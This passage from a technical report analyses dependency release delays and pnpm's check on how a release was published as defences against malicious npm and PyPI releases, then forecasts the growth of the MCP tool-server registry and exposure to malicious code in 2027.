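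Santos-Grueiro tested how well delays would have worked against the 41 releases that attackers published with stolen credentials. These releases came from 15 packages in 12 publicly reported incidents, ten on npm and two on PyPI, between 2018 and the `axios` attack.

If a registry removes a release before it is a day old, an installer with a strict one-day delay never fetches it. The test therefore needs only the times of publication and removal. Public sources gave an exact removal time for 17 releases and a latest possible time for 20. Santos-Grueiro inferred the removal time for three more and couldn't find it for the last one. The median release was online for 3.1 hours.

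| Delay | Malicious releases kept out | Incidents in which it kept out every release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 (88%) | 10 of 12 |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 11 of 12 |

No release with a known removal time was online for more than 2.5 days, so a three-day delay would have blocked as many of these releases as a seven-day one. The five releases that got past the one-day delay belonged to two JavaScript development tools, `eslint-config-prettier` and `@rspack/core`.

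Releases in the same incident usually have similar removal times, so the number of incidents is a better guide to uncertainty than the number of releases. Even if the 12 incidents were a random sample, 10 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share of about 55% to 95%.

The results also assume that the installer never makes an exception to the delay. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has used a one-day delay by default since version 11, but it accepts a newer release when no older version meets the project's requirements. In recent versions, this exception doesn't apply when users set the delay themselves.

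### pnpm's check on how a release was published

Since November 2025, pnpm has also offered an optional check that works regardless of a release's age. It ranks the public evidence of how each version reached npm, with trusted publishing highest, then provenance, then no evidence. pnpm stops the whole installation if a version's evidence is weaker than the strongest evidence for any version published earlier.

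The `axios` attack shows why checking how a version was published could work. The project had published version 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, while the attacker published 1.14.1 directly from the maintainer's account, so pnpm would have refused it.

But honest maintainers also publish by hand. In June 2023, the developers of `semver`, which compares version numbers, released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a security flaw. A month later, a maintainer applied the same fix to the older 6.x series and released it as 6.3.1 without provenance. pnpm flags 6.3.1 as a possible takeover.

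Santos-Grueiro measured how much the check disrupts installs by trying to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The check blocked 16 popular packages (1.6%) and 76 recently updated ones (7.6%). `semver` 6.3.1 caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages, because other packages depend on it. Of 4,516 public projects that had turned on the check, 994 had made an exception for that version.

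The benefit is limited because many packages have no evidence from earlier versions to compare with. Of the 1,654 compromised packages in Santos-Grueiro's data on npm malware advisories, only 289 (17.5%) had an earlier version with provenance or trusted publishing. A few large campaigns strongly affect that figure, and the study's 95% interval is 6.5% to 43.9%. The share should rise as more projects adopt these methods.

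In the 12 incidents, the check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past it:

- For 13 releases, the earlier versions had only provenance. The attacker could have added provenance from a different source code repository, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not that it names the right project.
- For the two `axios` releases, the attacker controlled the account and could have registered a new trusted publisher.

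The remaining two were releases of `ultralytics` on PyPI, where the attacker had only a token.

Combining the check with a one-day delay would have kept out all 41 releases, because the check flagged all five that stayed up for more than a day. But those five came from only two incidents, and the attackers could have added the missing provenance. Added to a seven-day delay, the check would have caught only one more release.

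Comparing versions only within the same series would reduce false alarms but would also miss some attacks. The maintainers of `axios` had published 0.30.3 without provenance, so the malicious 0.30.4 would have looked normal. Skipping old releases is a better way to avoid most false alarms. When Santos-Grueiro set pnpm to check only releases from the past 30 days, every popular package passed, and failures among recently updated packages fell from 77 to 19.

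This age limit has to be longer than the release delay. A project that waits seven days and checks only releases less than seven days old checks nothing except packages it has exempted from the delay. Of 588 projects that set both, 157 made this mistake.

### Attacks that last longer than the delay

The test favours delays because it includes only attacks that someone noticed, traced to stolen credentials and described in public. Santos-Grueiro also excluded attacks through a project's own build workflow and included only one or two packages from the largest campaigns.

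Twelve incidents are also a small part of recent activity. StepSecurity, a security company, counted 47 attacks from March to July 2026. Most known attacks were short in other reviews too, but those reviews cover many of the same famous cases. Nesbitt cites William Woodruff's count, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* mentions a review of 21 incidents and concludes that a delay could have stopped most of the short-lived releases.

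The advisory data gives a less favourable result than the 12 incidents. Of 4,229 malicious versions, 76% had an advisory within a day of publication and 83% within a week. These percentages probably understate how many a delay would keep out, since npm often removes a release before the advisory appears. But they exclude undiscovered attacks.

Suppose a malicious version stays available for *T* days and a user's installer has a delay of *D* days. The time during which that user can install it is:

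**max(0, T − D)**

The table applies this to attacks of different lengths.

| Attack | Time available | Left after 1 day | Left after 3 days | Left after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `axios` 1.14.1 | 2 h 54 min | None | None | None |
| `litellm` | 2 h 32 min | None | None | None |
| `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | Up to 8 days | 7 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| XZ Utils | 34 days | 33 days | 31 days | 27 days |

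XZ Utils is a compression program included in many Linux systems. An attacker spent months gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor in early 2024. Maric describes how Andres Freund discovered it by accident after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Malicious code also stayed available for weeks in `event-stream`, an npm package whose attacker likewise gained control by persuading the maintainer.

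Some malware lasts far longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It had 37,100 downloads and was available from March 2021 to November 2024, so no practical release delay would have made much difference.

Attackers could also adapt to delays by writing malware that does nothing for the first week, as Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) warns. Waiting is risky for someone using a stolen account, because the real maintainer may notice the unauthorised release. The risk is much lower if the attacker is the maintainer, as with `postmark-mcp`. Wider use of delays might therefore stop many attacks made through stolen accounts, but make attacks that wait out the delay a larger share of those that remain.

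### Late fixes

A delay also holds back useful releases, and *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) lists slower bug fixes and security patches among the drawbacks. The usual answer is to exempt security updates. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, proposes them immediately and also turns off any delay in pnpm or Yarn that would block the fix.

That exemption works only if the tool can identify a release as a vulnerability fix. Most of the Java vulnerabilities that Hasan and colleagues studied were fixed in a release before they were publicly announced, and an update tool would delay such a release like any other. The three extra days are still shorter than the usual wait, since even projects with automated updates typically took more than a week to adopt a fix.

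Projects that fix exact versions can still benefit from a release delay. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated npm installations at past dates and found that fixing the versions of direct dependencies left projects with more outdated code and, in larger projects, increased their exposure to malicious updates. Lockfiles also fix the versions of indirect dependencies, but a delay is still useful whenever someone updates the lockfile.

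### If everyone waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install a release first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited three days, nobody would be attacked on the first day, but the malware might also go unnoticed. Attacks would then last longer than the short removal times in the 12 incidents suggest.

quad, in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, makes a similar objection. A commenter there replied that security companies find attacks by scanning new releases, and do so eagerly because a discovery is good publicity. A scanner can examine a package without anyone having to install it on a working computer.

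The attacks of March 2026 partly support that reply. An employee of StepSecurity filed the `axios` reports that the attacker deleted. But Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that victims discovered the `litellm` attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines. Without that bug or those early users, the malware might have lasted longer.

Many people still install new releases quickly. Datadog Security Labs reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Many more users could delay installation and there would still be some early users, though the fairness objection would remain.

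Paterson's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release for a few days. Scanners and volunteers could inspect the release during that time, and the registry would notify all its maintainers. Debian Linux already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing release. A queue would also protect people who never change their settings. However, a registry would need staff to release urgent fixes early, and nobody has measured how well a queue would work on npm or PyPI.

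Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release's age is weak evidence of its safety. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases, but it accepts that a short delay is a reasonable extra safeguard. Delays and inspection work well together because a delay gives scanners time to find a problem.

### Which tools now wait by default

Five JavaScript package managers added a delay setting within about six months, starting with pnpm in September 2025. npm added one in February 2026, and the main Python installers now have one too. Far fewer tools turn it on by default.

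| Tool | Delay | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, from version 11 | 1 day | Yes, with exceptions when no older version fits |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Yes, except for security updates |
| Renovate, another update tool | 3 days for npm packages | Only in its "best practices" settings |
| VS Code, a code editor | 2 hours for extensions | Yes, for automatic updates only |
| npm and pip | Chosen by the user | No |

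Dependabot began delaying version updates by default on 14 July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Before that, few projects had chosen a delay. Among the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration (*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, 2026). Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted a delay between July 2025 and April 2026.

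None of the 135 had given it up entirely by the end of the study, although three had removed it temporarily while investigating why Dependabot wasn't working. This is weak evidence about long-term use, because adoption grew fastest in the last two months. Some of that growth may have been a response to the `axios` attack.

Tanaka and colleagues could identify a reason in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 cases, developers were responding to a warning from an automated security checker. Most projects used one simple setting, and seven days was the most common choice. Defaults and warnings therefore probably matter more than detailed options.

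The adoption figures and the new default don't show whether delays have prevented infections. GitHub could test this by comparing how many Dependabot proposals before and after 14 July contained a release that later proved malicious. Dividing each count by the number of malicious releases in that period would help account for changes in the frequency of attacks.

### Local and remote tool servers

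An installer can enforce a delay only if the registry records when each version appeared and still offers older ones. npm and PyPI do both, so a delay can protect people who run local tool servers installed from them, covering both the server's own package and its dependencies. If a server rebuilds every two days, as Corelight's does, and a malicious release is online for three hours, a strict one-day delay would cut the chance of installing that release from about 6% to zero.

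The delay has to apply wherever the agent starts the server. Paterson points out that running `pip install litellm` outside a project bypasses that project's settings, and agents often launch servers outside any project. PyPI recommends setting the delay once for the whole computer.

The recorded date also has to describe the code the user receives. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code change, not the release date. Nesbitt notes that a version prepared 100 days ago but released yesterday would therefore pass a seven-day delay.

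A remote server doesn't give the client a release date or a choice of version, so any change to its code takes effect on the next call. An application could keep using an old copy of the tool descriptions for a few days, but its calls would still run the new code.

The official MCP registry records when each new entry appears, so an application could wait a few days before adopting a server's new address. If an attacker used a stolen account to redirect a server, the owner would have those days to notice before users moved to the new address. But if the owner had moved the server and shut down the old address, the server would stop working for users until the delay ended.

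The operator of a remote server can also use a delay when updating its own packages. This would protect users from an attack like the one on `axios`, but not from a dishonest operator. Users also can't check whether the operator uses one.

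## Forecasting exposure from growth, prevalence and time to removal

Release delays shorten the time in which users can install a malicious version. How much harm that prevents next year depends on how many people install tool servers, how often attackers succeed and how long each attack lasts. The size of the official MCP registry is the easiest starting point for a forecast, because several people counted its entries in 2026.

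### How fast the official registry grew

Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry as a preview on 8 September 2025. Digital Applied's *MCP Adoption Statistics 2026* (2026), published by a marketing firm, reports 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026. *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan's census, found 21,643 in August. The time the registry took to double is:

**doubling time = days between counts × ln 2 / ln(later count ÷ earlier count)**

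The census doesn't give an exact day, so the two counts could be 69 to 99 days apart, which makes the doubling time 59 to 85 days. Other counts narrow this range. The latest comes from AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, which lists the registry's servers and a few from another source.

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Source | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
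| 30 April | 3,510 | *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* | – |
| 24 May | 9,652 | Digital Applied | 16 days |
| 14 July | 16,548 | Afsar | 66 days |
| 28 July | 18,966 | *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* | 71 days |
| 22 August | 24,135 | Afsar | 72 days |
| 5 December | 78,140 | AgentMarketIndex | 62 days |

If growth was steady between 28 July and 22 August, Kraishan downloaded the registry around 10 August, and the doubling time since 24 May was about 67 days.

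The May and August figures seem to count the same thing. Digital Applied counted 28,959 version records separately, or three per server, close to the 3.4 in the census. Bharti's data is also consistent with this. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* reports 12,193 different servers seen by about 13 June, close to the roughly 11,900 that steady growth between the May and July counts would give.

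The April figure doesn't fit the later growth rate, at which the registry would already have had about 7,500 servers on 30 April. Publishers may have added thousands in May, or Bharti's earliest copy may have been incomplete. Secondhand figures are even less reliable. Digital Applied's *MCP Server Ecosystem Tracker* (2026) put the registry at about 2,000 servers a day after the same marketing firm counted 9,652. The lower figure is probably an older number repeated.

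### What another year of doubling would mean

At the doubling times calculated from the May and August counts, the registry would have between 425,000 and 1.55 million servers in August 2027. Starting from the December count and doubling every 62 days gives 4.6 million by December 2027, close to the 5.1 million packages that npm had in January 2025. Another year of doubling at that rate would bring the total to about 276 million, or more than five servers for each of the world's roughly 50 million developers. AI agents can write servers too, so the number of developers isn't a strict limit, but few of those servers would have any users.

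Growth will probably slow sooner, because some of it comes from owners registering servers that already existed. Anthropic cited more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, nearly three times the number Bharti found in the registry the following April. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched 41 directories and several other sources in November and found 122,656 published packages and 332,130 remote addresses, of which 101,363 answered as MCP servers. Owners could still register many of these, but the supply is limited.

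Older directories have grown at very different rates. Guo and colleagues found 16,646 servers on MCP.so and 14,280 on MCP Market in mid-2025. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 17,858 on MCP.so, an increase of 7%, and 30,136 on MCP Market, more than double the earlier count. Neither directory's growth rate can therefore be used as the rate for tool servers as a whole.

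Rapid growth in a skill registry can end abruptly. ClawHub had 2,857 skills around 1 February and more than 10,700 on 16 February, doubling about every eight days. At that pace it would have had about 100 million by 31 May, but it had 67,453, only slightly more than in April.

Counts from sites that index GitHub need even more caution. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and one other site. By 6 June, SkillsMP alone listed about 1.64 million, nearly 17 times as many. When such a site adds an old project with 500 skills, its total rises by 500 even if nobody has written or installed anything new. Copies also raise the total. A better growth series would date each skill from its first appearance on GitHub and count identical copies once.

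### Three scenarios for malicious code in 2027

Exposure depends on installations, which don't grow in step with listings. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of the official toolkits for MCP software rose from more than 90 million to more than 700 million in a year. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, reports that tool calls by ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. Downloads of local servers seem to have grown much less. PulseMCP estimated 67 million for April 2026, and AgentMarketIndex counted 99 million in the 30 days before 5 December, though their methods differed.

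A forecast for malicious code in local servers can use the exposure formula with severity held constant, which leaves three quantities:

**exposure = installations × share affected during the year × days each case lasts**

The share has to cover everyone affected at any time in the year. Prevalence on a single day already depends on how long cases last, so multiplying it by the duration would count the duration twice.

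All the inputs below are assumptions, though some have a basis in past cases.

| Input for 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active installations | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| Share that receives malicious code | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Days until discovery | 0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| Further days until removal from the computer | 0.5 | 4 | 42 |
| **Result in installation-days** | **200** | **80,000** | **32 million** |

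The middle estimate of installations assumes that each installation now causes 15 downloads a month and that the number of installations grows by half. The low estimate assumes 50 downloads a month per installation and no growth, and the high estimate assumes four downloads a month per installation and a doubling of installations.

The low share is roughly the proportion of npm packages that attackers compromised per year between 2023 and 2026. The higher shares are guesses that allow for attackers choosing popular servers. The middle duration matches the eight days that `postmark-mcp` may have been available. The duration in the high scenario is based on `omnicogg`, a malicious skill that stayed on ClawHub for at least six weeks after its discovery.

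The share affected contributes most to the spread. Changing it alone moves the middle result between 8,000 and 800,000 installation-days, compared with 10,000 to 640,000 for duration alone and 16,000 to 400,000 for the number of installations alone.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high. Suppose each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs vary independently on a logarithmic scale. The 80% interval for the result is then about 2,400 to 2.6 million installation-days, so its upper end is about 1,100 times its lower end. Knowing the exact number of installations would reduce that ratio to about 500, while knowing the exact share affected would reduce it to about 190. Sampling servers for malicious code would therefore improve this forecast more than better download counts would.

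The interval still understates the effect of rare, large attacks. The most downloaded listing, an add-on for the design tool Storybook, accounts for 15% of the downloads that AgentMarketIndex measured. If it also had 15% of 10 million installations, and each fetched new code every two days, a malicious release that lasted three hours would reach about 94,000 installations. That single attack would affect nine times as many as the middle scenario. Most years might have no such attack, so a forecast should report the chance of one separately.

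Accidental flaws need a different calculation because they can last for years. If the census's corrected rate of 7.6% stayed the same, the number of registry listings with a high-severity weakness would have risen from about 1,800 on 22 August to 5,900 on 5 December. But new servers may change the rate. If only 5% of those added since August were flawed, the overall rate would fall to 5.8%. Kraishan attributes most of the problem to unsafe default settings in the templates and frameworks developers use. Safer defaults could therefore quickly lower the rate among new servers without fixing existing ones.

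### How well the forecasting methods work

Trend lines need the least data, and they can be tested against the registry counts. In August, extrapolating the doubling time since July would have given about 66,700 servers for 5 December, 15% too few. Extending a straight line through the same two counts would have given 44,600, or 43% too few. But the choice of starting dates can matter more than the shape of the line. Extrapolating the doubling time between 30 April and 24 May would have given about 83,000 servers by 14 July, five times the real number. Afsar warns that two snapshots can't establish a trend.

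A daily rate can be just as misleading when the question is how long something lasts. Bharti measured a median of 1.465% of registry entries changing per day. If every entry were equally likely to change, the share changed after 30 days would be:

**1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%**

When Bharti followed groups of servers over time, only 11.9% had changed after 30 days. After 89 days, 19% had changed, compared with a predicted 73%. The prediction was too high because the same servers kept changing. Of 18,748 servers, 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes. Estimates of how long malicious servers last could be wrong in the same way if a few publishers account for most of the cases.

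Survival models avoid this mistake by following each case from its start. They also make use of cases that were still open when the study ended. The usual estimate multiplies one term for each day on which a removal occurs:

**share still online = product of (1 − removed that day ÷ still under observation)**

Suppose researchers follow ten malicious servers. Registries remove four on day 1 and two on day 5. The researchers stop following two others on day 10, while both are still online. Of the remaining two, one is removed on day 20 and the other is still online on day 30. The estimated share online is 60% after day 1, 60% × 4/6 = 40% after day 5, and 40% × 1/2 = 20% after day 20. Averaging the lifetimes of only the seven removed servers would give 4.9 days and hide that some last much longer.

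Such a model needs accurate start and end dates. Bharti first used the registry's publication date as the start and got a plausible but wrong result, because the registry resets that date with every new version. Of 885 servers that disappeared from at least one snapshot, only 133 were missing at the end, so treating every disappearance as a removal would have given the wrong end date about 85% of the time. Survival models also cannot include malicious servers that nobody has discovered.

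A simulation of the dependency graph is better suited to the worst case, because it shows which servers would fail together. In the six-package example from npm, suppose an attacker takes over `parse`, and `web` and `mail` each have a 50% chance of accepting the malicious version. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Packages that accept it | Packages affected | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0 |
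| `mail` only | `mail`, `blog` | 2 |
| `web` only | `web`, `shop`, `blog` | 3 |
| Both | `web`, `mail`, `shop`, `blog` | 4 |

The average is 2.25 packages, but there is a 25% chance that all four are affected. A real simulation would repeat this for thousands of packages and include when people install updates. It would need installation data to estimate how many users are affected, and it would miss remote servers whose dependencies aren't public.

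Bharti also tested a forecast of which registry entries would change next. Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days and selected the top 5%. These included 26% to 29% of the existing servers that later changed, five to six times as many as a random choice would have found. But they made up only 13% to 17% of all the servers that changed, because about half of those had joined the registry after the ranking. This problem is much larger for a year-ahead forecast of a registry that doubles every few months, since most of the servers it covers don't exist yet.

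### Whether npm and PyPI are a guide

Local tool servers usually come from npm and PyPI, so the malware history of those registries is relevant to them. Attackers can use the same methods, including stolen accounts and misleading names, and the registries' administrators handle removals. The ClawHub campaign also resembled the mass uploads that package registries have faced for years.

But the registries' malware history is too erratic to give a growth rate. In 2025 ReversingLabs' malware count fell on PyPI but rose across all registries, so a forecaster who applied the overall trend to PyPI would have got the direction wrong. If the two oldest comparable registries can diverge like this, a newer one may not follow either. Their history is more useful for estimating how quickly administrators remove malware, because tool servers on npm and PyPI go through the same removal process.

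A count of malicious packages also covers a shrinking share of the ecosystem. Afsar found that the number of remote-only servers in the official registry grew by 70% between 14 July and 22 August, compared with 26% for servers available only as packages. An attack on a remote server may leave no malicious package to count. Remote servers also carry advertising, which malware statistics don't cover because it isn't malware. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 remote servers, and 64.9% of the advertising links they collected hid their destination. An agent has to open those links to find out where they lead.

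AI could also change how past attacks relate to future ones. Coding agents make servers easy to publish, so the number of listings grows much faster than the number of users. Flaws will become less prevalent if the agents copy a safe template, but copying an unsafe one will put the same flaw in thousands of servers.

The effect of using AI to find flaws faster is equally uncertain. Finding a flaw sooner can reduce how long it lasts, but only if a maintainer responds. In the high scenario above, cutting the time to discovery from 22 days to two would reduce the total duration only from 64 days to 44. Attackers can use the same tools to find accidental flaws, so more of these flaws might be exploited before anyone fixes them. Past rates are therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting a few months ahead, but a full-year forecast needs a much wider interval.

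### A forecast that others could score

A useful forecast gives a date, a quantity that anyone can measure later, and an interval with a probability. For example, there is an 80% probability that a complete download of the official MCP registry on 1 March 2027 will contain between 100,000 and 205,000 different server names marked as active. The lower bound is the count if the registry adds servers at half its average daily pace since August, and the upper bound is the count if it keeps doubling every 62 days. The forecast has to specify server names because counting version records instead gave a total three times as high in May.

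Forecasters can compare such intervals with a standard score, in which lower is better:

**score = width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it**

The factor of 10 applies to 80% intervals. If the registry had 150,000 servers, the forecast above would score 105,000, and a wider one of 80,000 to 300,000 would score 220,000. If it had 220,000 servers, the narrow forecast would score 255,000 and the wide one would still score 220,000. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but about eight in ten such intervals should contain the true value.

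The same approach works for time to removal. A forecaster could take all npm and PyPI packages listed in the registry on 1 January 2027 and predict that, of their malicious versions published in the first half of the year, npm and PyPI will remove between 60% and 95% within 24 hours. A version would count as malicious if npm or PyPI confirmed it, and all versions from one attack would count as a single case, using the one that stayed online longest. With fewer than ten cases, the result would depend too much on chance to be worth scoring. The scorer should also wait until at least the end of September, because scoring earlier would miss the attacks that take longest to discover and make removal look faster than it was.
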